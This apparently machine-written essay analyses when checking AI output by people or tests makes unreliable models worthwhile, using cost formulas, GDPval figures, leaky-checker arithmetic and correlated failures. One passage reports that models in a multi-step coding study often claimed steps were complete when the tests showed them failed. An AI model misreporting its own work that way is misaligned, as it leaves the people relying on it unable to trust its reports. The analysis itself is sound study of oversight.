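# Cheap verification and human checking as substitutes for AI reliability

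## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, draft documents and prove theorems, and they get some of this work wrong. Users can wait for better systems, or they can check each piece of work before using it, discard what fails and ask again. Factories have long handled imperfect machines this way, by inspecting the parts at the end of the line and scrapping the bad ones. The argument is that checking can substitute for a more reliable system if it is accurate and takes little time or money, so an AI that succeeds only some of the time may still be very valuable.

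An AI's success rate on a task is the share of its attempts that are good enough to use. A checker, which may be a person or a program, accepts or rejects each attempt. If the checker never errs, everything it accepts is right, and a low success rate increases the number of attempts needed without letting errors through. An AI that succeeds one time in ten has about a 90 percent chance of producing at least one good output in 22 attempts, if the attempts are independent. So anyone who wants reliable work can pay for a better AI or for more attempts and more checking. Which is cheaper depends on the price of an attempt, the price of a check and what a person would charge to do the job by hand.

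### A lock and a test

*What is the computational cost of automating brilliance or serendipity?*, a lecture for Princeton students (Finkelstein, 2010), gives the everyday example of a combination lock with three numbers, each from 0 to 39. A thief who cannot pick the lock faces 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 combinations, and trying them all at ten seconds each would take more than a week without sleep. Each try leaves no doubt about the result, since the lock either opens or stays shut. Now suppose the owner has half forgotten the code and guesses right about one time in twenty. The owner's guesses are very unreliable, but the lock will still be open in a few minutes.

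In software, the closest thing to a cheap check is a test, a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much tests can improve the results of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which was not a leading model even then. The model was given SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problem reports from public software projects. With one attempt at each problem, it solved 15.9 percent. With 250 separate attempts at each, and the projects' own tests to pick out the ones that worked, it solved 56 percent. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. The same tests both selected and graded the fixes, so a fix that passed them but broke something else would have counted as a success.

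Brown and colleagues also tried a set of mathematics problems for which they had no such test. As a small Llama model went from 100 attempts per problem to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. To choose one answer per problem, the researchers tried taking the most common answer and scoring answers with a second model. The largest gain from either method was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent of problems answered correctly, so both methods still failed to pick an available right answer more than half the time.

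*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the term "generation-verification gap" for this shortfall between what a model can produce and what anyone can pick out. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, reaches much the same conclusion, that repeated attempts make a useful candidate more likely to appear but don't make it easier to recognise. Recognising it takes information from another source, such as a test, a proof checker or a reviewer who knows the task. Attempts are therefore worth little without a check, and most of what follows is about checking.

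### Where the argument comes from

Computer scientists have studied the gap between finding a solution and checking one for more than fifty years. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* illustrates it with a housing problem. Four hundred students want rooms, only one hundred can have them, and the Dean has a list of pairs who must not both get a place. Checking a proposed list of one hundred students is easy, because it only requires confirming that none of the 4,950 possible pairs among them is on the Dean's list. Finding such a list from scratch seems hopeless, because there are more ways to choose one hundred students from four hundred than there are atoms in the known universe.

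In 1971 Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently turned this into a precise question, which is whether the classes P and NP are the same. P is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can find quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has publicly settled the question. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe the classes differ, meaning that some problems are harder to solve than to check. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of a related algebraic conjecture.

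The case for checking AI output relies on the observation that some answers are easier to check than to find, and it doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. Checking a finished Sudoku is quicker than solving one either way. The theory is also limited to problems with an exact rule for what counts as a solution, such as the Dean's list in the housing problem, and a request for a good marketing plan has no such rule. Only evidence about ordinary work can show how much of it resembles the housing problem. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe how some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. He argues that this has become one of the most important ideas in AI because developers can now train models by trial and reward across many kinds of task.

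The version of the argument in which a person does the checking draws heavily on Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving as Tesla's director of AI. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk to students, he described a loop in which the AI generates, the person verifies, and they repeat. He wanted the loop to run as fast as possible and saw two ways to speed it up.

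One approach is to make verifying easier. Reading raw text is slow, so a good programming tool shows a proposed change as a diff, with added lines in green and removed lines in red, and lets the programmer accept or reject it with a keystroke. The other is what Karpathy called keeping the AI "on the leash". He preferred to ask for small, concrete pieces because, even if a 1,000-line change arrives instantly, he still has to check that it does the right thing and has no bugs or security holes, and this reading uses up the time saved in writing. He also advised spending longer on the instructions, since a vague request is more likely to fail the check and require another round.

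AI systems have improved a lot since that talk. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, dated the change in his own work to December 2025, when the pieces of code he asked for kept coming out fine and he could no longer remember the last time he had corrected one. He began handing over whole features at a time. He still checks the work, and he says serious engineers still inspect diffs, write tests and limit the AI's permissions. This is one programmer's experience, but it suggests that a higher success rate may lead people to check bigger pieces before it leads them to stop checking.

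### Checkers, their errors and two ways to use an AI

A *checker* is anything that accepts or rejects an output, such as the lock, a software test, an editor reading a draft or a second AI reviewing the first. Some checkers can handle more work than a person could realistically read. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The result included 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. At 1,000 lines an hour, a person would need more than eight working years to read it.

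A *false acceptance* happens when a checker passes a wrong output. Karpathy's 2026 account describes a near miss. He had built a small app with a paid service, and the AI's code matched each payment to a user's Google account by email address. The code looks sensible, and it would pass any test in which the customer used one address for both. But if a customer paid from a different address, the app would not link the purchase to their account. Karpathy's remedy was to insist on a permanent identifier for each user.

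A *false rejection* occurs when a checker rejects a correct output. For example, if a test requires a program to print "file not found" and a correct fix makes it print "no such file", the test fails and the fix is discarded. A false rejection wastes an attempt, which may take little effort to replace, whereas a false acceptance puts a mistake into use marked as correct.

Programmers do much of their checking on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code. For example, an AI that has fixed a fault in a login page opens a pull request with the diff and a short explanation. Tests run automatically, then a colleague reads the change and either merges it into the shared code, asks for revisions or rejects it.

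The last two terms describe how people use an AI, and the same model can fill either role. A *checked assistant* is an AI whose work a person or a test approves before anyone uses it. An *autonomous worker* is an AI whose work goes into use without anyone approving each piece. For example, a model that answers customers' emails is a checked assistant if a clerk reads every reply before it goes out, and an autonomous worker if the replies go straight to the customers. Karpathy drew a similar line using the comic-book hero Iron Man, whose suit can extend what its wearer does or fly by itself as a robot. He told the students that they should build more suits and fewer robots when working with fallible models.

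He also spoke of an "autonomy slider". In the programming tool Cursor, the user can let the AI complete a line, rewrite a passage, rewrite a file or work across the whole project. The slider sets how much the AI does between checks, which is different from whether it is an assistant or an autonomous worker. An AI that rewrites an entire project overnight is still a checked assistant if somebody reviews the result before using it.

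### Why it matters for forecasts

Many forecasts predict when AI will do some class of work unaided. An AI that gets six invoices in ten right is far from that point, and no company would let it pay suppliers by itself. But if a clerk can quickly spot the four it gets wrong, it might already take over much of the work. Large effects could then arrive well before AI can work unaided, and a forecaster who watches only for that milestone would expect them too late.

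Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a forecast that changed because of this point (SWE means software engineering). The post measures tasks by how long they take people, and looks for the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, that length seemed to be about 20 times what it was on the standard set of tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The author had expected about four times. The post attributes the difference to the AI's ability to write its own tests and work against them for a very long time, repairing bad decisions when they show up as failed tests. In two trials on projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of labour, the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality and had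 various bugs.

The author raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a little under 30, partly for this reason and partly because of stronger models than expected and a coming increase in computing power. The author acknowledges that the finding has limits, because most current AI research is not easy to check. Finding out whether an idea works often takes an expensive experiment, and interpreting the result takes judgment. A forecaster who generalised from the software projects to all of AI research would be assuming the point in question.

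### Three conditions

The argument works where the check is cheap, the check is accurate, and a failure does no harm before the check.

Verification is "cheap" here if it takes little effort compared with doing the task by hand. A Sudoku easily meets this standard, but a summary of twenty research papers may not if the only way to be sure of it is to read the papers. The effort of checking also includes the time a person needs to understand what they are looking at, which was Karpathy's complaint about the 1,000-line change.

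*Automation and Validation*, a post on the website of the mathematical consultant John D. Cook, points out that an AI that is right 90 percent of the time could be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10 percent. This is difficult because AI is built to produce plausible output, so its errors look much like its correct answers. Simple consistency checks help, such as confirming that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out, but a payment can balance and still go to the wrong person. Even a flawless checker may check the wrong thing. While working for Amazon's drone programme, the post's author examined collision-avoidance software that had been formally proved correct, but the proof covered only objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same altitude, conditions that real aircraft don't meet.

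The third condition is that a wrong attempt must do no harm before it can be rejected. A wrong combination leaves the lock as it was, so the owner can keep guessing. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong codes does not allow this, although testing a code is just as quick. Driving is a worse case, since a steering error can do damage before anyone can reject it. Karpathy described a half-hour ride in a self-driving car around Palo Alto in 2013, without a single intervention, which persuaded him that the technology was imminent. Twelve years later, he said, people were still involved in much of the driving. Computer work can often be arranged so that failure is harmless, for example by running code on an isolated machine, holding emails in a drafts folder, or requiring a signature for payments. Where this is not possible, even an easy and accurate check comes too late, and the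 AI has to be right the first time.

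## The cost of trying, checking and trying again

A short calculation shows how cheap a check has to be. Suppose for now that the check never errs and that a failed attempt does no harm. Four quantities then decide whether using the AI pays:

- H, the doing cost, is what it costs a person to do the task without AI.
- a, the attempt cost, is what one AI attempt costs, including the time spent instructing it.
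- v, the checking cost, is what it costs to decide whether one output is good enough.
- p is the AI's success rate.

Suppose a programmer would charge $100 to write a script that totals a company's sales by region. An AI attempt costs $2 and produces a correct script 30 percent of the time. If the company already has correct totals for last year, someone can run the script on last year's sales and compare the results, which costs $10. Otherwise, the programmer must read the code and work through a sample of sales by hand, which costs $60.

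### The break-even success rate

The simplest plan is to try the AI once and do the job by hand if it fails. The user always pays for the attempt and the check, and pays for the manual work with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is

a + v + (1 − p)H.

With the $10 check this comes to 2 + 10 + 70 = $82, a saving of $18. The plan costs less than doing the job by hand whenever p is greater than (a + v)/H. That ratio is the *break-even success rate*, which is 12 percent here.

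The other plan is to keep trying until an attempt passes. Let N be the average number of attempts this takes. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p it leaves the user back at the start, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost is therefore

(a + v)/p,

or 12/0.3 = $40 for the script. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same formula for a chain of n steps, each of which the AI repeats until a perfect checker accepts it. If one call to the model costs 1, a check costs c and a call fails with probability ε, the chain costs n(1 + c)/(1 − ε) on average.

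Retrying until success beats H when p is greater than (a + v)/H, the same threshold as before. Each attempt costs a + v and has a probability p of saving H. If the first attempt is worth making, so is the second, because a failure leaves the job and the odds unchanged.

Most people would give up at some point. If they allow up to n attempts and then do the job by hand, the expected cost is

(a + v) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p + (1 − p)ⁿ × H.

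This is a weighted average of the cost of retrying until an attempt succeeds, (a + v)/p, and the cost of doing the job by hand, H. The weight on H is the chance that all n attempts fail, which shrinks as n grows. Extra attempts therefore move the cost towards (a + v)/p, which saves money if (a + v)/p is less than H and adds to the cost if it is more.

| Plan for the $100 script, with p = 30% | Check costs $10 | Check costs $60 |
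|---|---|---|
| One attempt, then by hand | $82 | $132 |
| Up to two attempts, then by hand | $69 | $154 |
| Up to five attempts, then by hand | $50 | $189 |
| Retry until success | $40 | $207 |
| Break-even success rate | 12% | 62% |

The AI is the same in both columns. With the $60 check, using it loses money on the first attempt and loses more with each further attempt allowed. Making the AI free would only lower the break-even success rate from 62 to 60 percent. Even an AI that was right every time would cost $62 per script if someone still checked each one, so it could reduce the cost of the work by a factor of 1.6 at most. With the $10 check, the AI cuts the cost by more than half even though it fails most of the time. Either halving the combined cost of the attempt and the check or doubling the success rate would lower the cost of retrying from $40 to $20.

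Some real checks cost much less than $10 in $100. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for AI image editing, prices each attempt as the model's fee plus about 28 cents for a person to check the result, based on 20 seconds at $50 an hour. If the same person needed ten minutes to make the edit by hand, the check would add about 3 percentage points to the break-even rate.

These are averages, and individual cases can go badly. An AI that succeeds 30 percent of the time fails eight times in a row about 6 percent of the time, and by then the script's owner has spent $96 for nothing. Trying again is still the right choice if the odds are unchanged, but in practice repeated failures suggest that the task is hard for this AI. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows that the cost per completed task rises above the simple formula when some tasks are harder than others.

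### GDPval with the checking included

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies these formulas to data from professional work. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. A model's win rate, w, is how often the grader preferred its work.

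The researchers imagined an expert who asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the time the model takes and R is the time the expert takes to review. This is the one-attempt formula with M as the attempt cost, R as the checking cost and the win rate as the success rate. On average H was 404 minutes, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation, and R was 109 minutes, worth $86. For the version with repeated attempts, the researchers let the number of attempts grow without limit, which gives (M + R)/w.

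GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, 90 times faster than the experts. Its win rate was 39 percent, so an expert who tried it once would spend about 4.5 minutes waiting, 109 reviewing and, on average, 246 redoing the work, for a total of 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI, or 1.39 times faster with repeated attempts. The work would be 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts, compared with 474 times cheaper if nobody reviewed anything.

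| Model | Win rate | Speed gain with no review | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The break-even success rate for GPT-5 on these figures is 113.5/404, or 28 percent, and the rates for the other models are within a point of that. GPT-4o's success rate is well below break-even, so using it wastes the expert's time and retrying wastes more. o4-mini's is only just above it, so it saves little time. The ranking by raw speed is the exact reverse of the ranking after review, because all four models finish so quickly that their speed hardly matters next to the 109 minutes of review.

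In its announcement of GDPval, OpenAI said that frontier models were "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. It added that these figures covered only the models' running time and fees, not human oversight or the work of fitting the output into a real workplace, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark*. A forecast of the effect on jobs based on the 100x figure would be off by a factor of about 70 to 90 for GPT-5 in this workflow.

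The lower figures are also rough, and several of the assumptions make the AI look worse than it is. A draft counts as a failure unless the grader prefers it to the expert's own work, which is a higher standard than most employers set. When other experts graded GPT-5's losing drafts, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the success rate would be about 82 percent and GPT-5 would make the work roughly 2.2 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that real users improve their instructions after a failure and get quicker at reviewing, and that the comparison leaves out the review a person's work often needs.

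Other assumptions favour the AI. The tasks came with complete instructions, and the formula leaves out the time needed to write them. One attempt with GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes, so an expert who spent that long explaining the task would save nothing. The calculation also leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes, and graders marked roughly 3 percent of the losing drafts as catastrophic.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reworks the estimate without assuming that a failed draft has to be redone from scratch. If fixing one takes anywhere from no time to the full 404 minutes, the speedup from one attempt with GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56 times. The original estimate is therefore at the bottom of the range. The top of the range is 404 minutes divided by the time for one draft and one review, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the drafts. Even with an instant, perfect model,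 the speedup could not exceed 404/109, or about 3.7 times, unless the 109-minute review got faster.

Later models have much higher success rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking matched or beat the experts in 70.9 percent of comparisons and worked more than 11 times faster. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. Unlike the win rates in the table, these figures count ties as successes, so some of the rise comes from the looser definition.

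With GPT-5.2's figures and the same review time, the formula gives a gain of at least 1.5 times for one attempt and about 2 times for repeated attempts. If GPT-5.5 is as fast as GPT-5.2, its gains are about 2.0 and 2.4 times. Review would then take more than half of the total time for one attempt, so further gains would have to come mostly from quicker checking. The 109-minute review time is a stand-in taken from experts grading drafts for a study, and a reviewer who knows the client and the file may need much less.

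### Choosing how hard to check

GDPval's formula treats review time as fixed, but a reviewer can choose when to stop. Lijo models this choice as a search for an error that may not be there. An error takes κ minutes on average to find and R minutes to repair, and missing it takes up c minutes of somebody's time later. When a share q of drafts is wrong, total time is lowest if the reviewer checks for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R). If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time.

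With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold q† is about 0.85 percent. The best check lasts about 12 minutes if one draft in ten is wrong and less than a minute if one in a hundred is. In both cases, about 0.85 percent of the finished drafts still contain an error, because below that level more checking would take more time than it saves. A more reliable AI therefore saves this reviewer time without improving the finished work, until the error rate falls below the threshold and the reviewer can stop checking.

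This reviewer counts the full cost of a missed error, including any part that falls on other people. Employees may not. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who makes two choices, the probability d of handing a task to the AI and the effort s to put into checking the result. Checking with effort s finds an AI error with probability φ(s), and more effort finds more errors but with diminishing returns. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. In the notation used above, with v(s) for the cost of checking with effort s, the expected cost is

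(1 − d)H + d[a + v(s) + (1 − p)φ(s)H].

If the worker always delegates and always catches errors, this reduces to a + v + (1 − p)H, the cost of one attempt with a manual fallback. If the worker misses some errors, the cost is lower for the same amount of checking, since nobody redoes the tasks whose errors slip through. The saving shows up as wrong work, so the model has to count success as well as cost. A person working alone succeeds with probability p_w, and the overall chance of success is

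(1 − d)p_w + d[p + (1 − p)φ(s)p_w].

The worker gains from a success, loses from a failure, and bears the burden of the effort. The institution has its own gain and loss, and it counts only part of the worker's effort as a burden to itself. Huang and colleagues assume that, relative to how much each minds the effort, the institution has more at stake in getting the task right than the worker does.

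Their first result is that the worker always does one of three things: works by hand, delegates without checking, or delegates and checks. The worker's payoff changes in a straight line with d, so the best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing. A small change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can cause a sudden switch. After a minor software update, an office might switch from careful manual work to unchecked AI output, even though no one's attitude has changed. The switch is sudden partly because of the straight-line assumption. When the researchers added a cost that grows faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegated only part of the time and the switch became gradual.

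In the paper's numerical example, the worker's best choice hurts the institution. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and a failure loses the worker 6 and the institution 12. The institution also counts 30 percent of the worker's effort as a loss. The worker is right 75 percent of the time, and the AI is free and right 65 percent of the time. If the worker can't spot the AI's errors and doing the task takes effort worth 2, working by hand gives the worker 2.5 on average and delegating gives 3.1. The worker therefore delegates, and the institution's average payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

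A quicker worker, for whom the task takes effort worth only 1, gets 3.5 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating, so this worker ignores the AI. If the AI's success rate then rises from 65 to 70 percent, delegating gives 3.8 and the worker switches. As a result, the share of tasks done correctly drops from 75 to 70 percent and the institution's payoff drops from 7.2 to 6.2. Huang and colleagues find that better checking skills can backfire in a similar way, when a worker becomes just good enough at spotting errors to find delegating worthwhile but still misses enough of them to lower the institution's payoff.

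The worker and the institution also disagree about when checking is worthwhile. With the same numbers and one of the paper's formulas for catching errors, the first worker checks only if full effort would catch at least about a quarter of the AI's errors. Once the worker has delegated, the institution would want some checking even if full effort caught only about 4 percent of them. This disagreement can arise without laziness or misplaced trust, since the workers in the model know exactly how good the AI is. When the researchers let workers overestimate the AI, the losses spread to more of them.

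AI raises the institution's payoff when the worker is good enough at checking, and the skill required depends on how efficient the worker is at the task itself. As a result, a slow worker who checks well may become more valuable than a fast one who checks badly. Employers who can observe checking can also pay for it directly. In the model, such payments lead more workers to check and reduce the range of cases in which AI makes things worse, though the effect depends on the worker's abilities.

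To illustrate how to estimate the model's quantities, Huang and colleagues tried fitting it to data from a single clinician who read the same 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. A reading met their strict standard only if it agreed with expert readers on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone met it in 44.7 percent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent and the two together in 39.5 percent. The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI.

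In the fitted model, this happened because checking took 62 percent as long as reading the case from scratch and caught only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. Even if a check that slow caught every error, the AI would have to succeed on 62 percent of cases to break even, and it succeeded on 36.8 percent. On this reading, the AI saved time only because clinicians missed most of its errors. A clinician who caught every error in the same checking time, and then reread those cases from scratch, would have spent about 25 percent longer per case than without the AI.

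## Checks that let errors through and failures that repeat

The retry formulas hold only if the check is never wrong and a failed attempt doesn't change the odds that the next one succeeds. Real checks pass some wrong outputs, and an AI that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again, so retrying is less useful than the formulas suggest.

### What a leaky check lets through

Let x be the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that the check passes, and suppose for now that the check never rejects a right one. Of all attempts, a share p are right and pass, and a share (1 − p)x are wrong and pass. The wrong share of accepted outputs is therefore

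(1 − p)x / [p + (1 − p)x].

Suppose a check accepts every correct output and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time, about 1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong. That share rises to 19 percent at a success rate of 30 percent, and to 66 percent at a success rate of 5 percent. The check is equally good in all three cases, but an AI that is right 5 percent of the time makes 19 wrong outputs for each right one, and about two of the 19 get through. To keep the wrong share at 1 percent, the false acceptance rate could be at most 9 percent if the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time, 0.4 percent if it succeeds 30 percent of the time, and 0.05 percent if it succeeds 5 percent of the time.

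If the check also rejects a share r of the right outputs, p(1 − r) replaces p in the formula. Relying on an AI's own report that it has finished takes no extra work, but this check both passes wrong outputs and rejects right ones. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 long programming jobs, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps that build on the AI's own earlier code, and ran separate tests after every step. The models failed 65 percent of the steps. They reported a step complete, and named no shortcoming, on 73 percent of the steps they had passed and 52 percent of those they had failed. The formula then gives a wrong share of 57 percent among the steps reported complete, which matches the figure in the paper. Accepting only those steps would therefore lower the wrong share by just 8 percentage points, from 65 percent with no check.

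False rejections do more harm when there is no second attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) looked at an AI's fixes for 492 real software problems. With one attempt per problem, 32.5 percent of the fixes worked. Discarding fixes that an AI checker scored below 0.5 reduced the share of problems solved to 25.1 percent.

The false acceptance rate also depends on whose work is being checked. On one set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the same tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Anyone who switches to a better model therefore has to measure the rate again. The stronger model can still have the lower wrong share because it makes fewer errors. If Vicuna-7B succeeded 10 percent of the time and GPT-4o 90 percent, the formula would give wrong shares of 12 and 3 percent.

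### The cost of an accepted error

Let L be the loss from each accepted error, including the cost of eventually putting it right. If the user retries until something passes, the expected cost is

[a + v + (1 − p)xL] / [p + (1 − p)x].

For the $100 sales script, an attempt and the cheaper check together cost $12, and the AI succeeds 30 percent of the time. With x at 10 percent, the expected cost per script is (12 + 0.07L)/0.37. If errors did no harm, this would be $32, less than the $40 with a perfect check, because a wrong script that passes ends the search early. If a wrong total instead leads the company to buy $2,000 of stock it can't sell, the expected cost is $411, about four times the cost of doing it by hand.

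| Success rate | Cost per script with a perfect check | Cost with a leaky check, before losses | Wrong share of accepted scripts | Loss per error at which the AI stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $13 | $13 | 1% | $7,900 |
| 30% | $40 | $32 | 19% | $357 |
| 5% | $240 | $83 | 66% | $26 |

With a perfect check, nobody would use an AI that succeeds 5 percent of the time, since it would cost $240 to replace $100 of work. When the check lets errors through, the same AI appears to save $17. A company that tracked its spending on scripts but never traced the errors would think it had saved money.

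These thresholds assume that the programmer never makes mistakes. If 5 percent of the scripts written by hand were also wrong, the threshold at a 30 percent success rate would rise from $357 to about $485.

### Where retrying levels off

Accepted errors also limit how often retrying can succeed. If a check passes a share s of all attempts, and a share w of what passes is wrong, Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a right output after up to n attempts is

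(1 − w)[1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

More attempts bring the second factor closer to 1 but don't change the first. For the script, the chance is 73 percent after five attempts and 80 percent after ten, and it never exceeds 81 percent. With a perfect check, it would be 83 percent after five attempts and 97 percent after ten.

This matters when extrapolating from a small trial. Iyengar fitted the formula to 32 attempts per problem and predicted the results of up to 8,192 attempts. With simulated checking errors, the predictions missed by 1.9 percentage points on average. A power law fitted to the same early results missed by 7.6 points, because it predicted continued growth after success had levelled off. But with real software tests as the check, the formula missed by 2.1 points and the power law by only 2.8.

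*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) compares real checkers with a perfect one. Two models each made 16 attempts at each of 500 software problems. For the weaker model, picking a fix at random solved 22.6 percent of the problems, and a perfect checker would have solved 51.4 percent. Choosing with AI-written tests solved 33.6 percent. The best checker, which scored each fix against a rubric, solved 40.6 percent, so it missed more than a third of the possible gain over random choice.

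A better checker can improve results more than extra attempts do. In *SWE-World* (2026), one model solved 55.0 percent of a similar set of problems with a single attempt. With eight attempts, it solved 59.4 percent when one existing AI checker chose the fix, 59.6 percent with another, and 68.2 percent with the paper's own checker. Gains from extra attempts can also level off early. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) examined 185 collections of answers to test questions, each with scores from a checker, and calculated how often the highest-scoring answer was right. In the median collection, accuracy was within about 3 percentage points of its best value by the tenth answer.

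### Failures that repeat

Even a perfect check is no help if the AI never produces a correct output. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. Across METR's six runs of each task, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are close in length to GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time.

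If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50 percent, and five attempts at each task would solve about 66 percent of all tasks. More attempts can't raise that above 67 percent, because GPT-5 always fails on the remaining tasks. If it instead had a 50 percent chance on every task, five independent attempts would solve 97 percent. The 66 and 67 percent figures may be slightly pessimistic, since GPT-5 would still fail six times in a row about half the time on a task with a 10 percent success rate.

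Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that whenever success rates differ between tasks, retrying solves fewer of them than the average rate implies. For example, an AI that succeeds 90 percent of the time on one task and 10 percent on another averages 50 percent, which implies a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. The actual chances are 99 and 19 percent, which average 59 percent.

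Newer models show the same pattern. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) selected difficult programming tasks and ran seven models on them five times. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, includes three attempts per task for some models. The table compares both sets of results with those of Zeng and colleagues and with Iyengar's analysis of a set of mathematics problems.

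| Model | Source | Attempts | Success rate per attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Iyengar | 10 | 27% | 61% | 96% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | *GameLogicBench* | 3 | 45% | 63% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 5 | 27% | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Vrdoljak and colleagues | 5 | 23% | 36% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Zeng and colleagues | 4 | 19% | 32% | 56% |
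| Gemini 4 Argon | Zeng and colleagues | 4 | 10% | 28% | 35% |

The shortfall varies a lot between models. Gemini 4 Argon's runs were fairly close to independent, while GPT-6 Astra tended to repeat both its successes and its failures. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 100 tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* all five times, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5, so running it again helps less. Switching to another model may not help much either, since all nine models in *Multi-step SWE* failed the same 38 of the 69 jobs.

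### When to stop trying

On GPT-5's mix of tasks, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 50 percent on the first try to 17 percent after one failure and 10 percent after two. If doing a task by hand costs $100 and each attempt costs $12 including the check, the break-even success rate is 12 percent, so the second attempt is worth making and the third is not. The best plan is to make up to two attempts and do the task by hand if both fail, at an average cost of $60. Allowing five attempts raises the average to $66, more than the $62 for one attempt. If the attempts were independent, the five-attempt plan would cost only $26.

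A leaky check makes persistence riskier. The next table uses the same mix of tasks with a false acceptance rate of 10 percent.

| Attempt, if the check rejected all earlier ones | Chance that it is right | Chance that it is wrong if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | 47% |
| 4 | 6% | 63% |
| 5 | 3% | 77% |

Retrying until an output passes discards the errors that the check catches but accepts the first one it misses. Tasks that still haven't passed after several attempts are mostly ones the AI can't do, and an output for those can pass only if the check misses an error. An output that passes on the fifth attempt is therefore much more likely to be wrong than one that passes on the first. With no limit on attempts, 36 percent of accepted outputs would be wrong, because the check would eventually accept a wrong output for every task the AI can't do.

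In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this effect in models of that time. For each of a set of short problems, they generated 200 programs, accepted the first that passed the original tests, and graded it with far more thorough tests. One problem was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew with the number of attempts, steeply for some models and gradually for others, because the models solved the easy problems early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

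Stroebl and colleagues then scored each correct program as a gain of 1 and each incorrect program that was accepted as a loss of up to 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the scoring didn't penalize extra attempts. With a high enough loss, it was best not to use the model at all.

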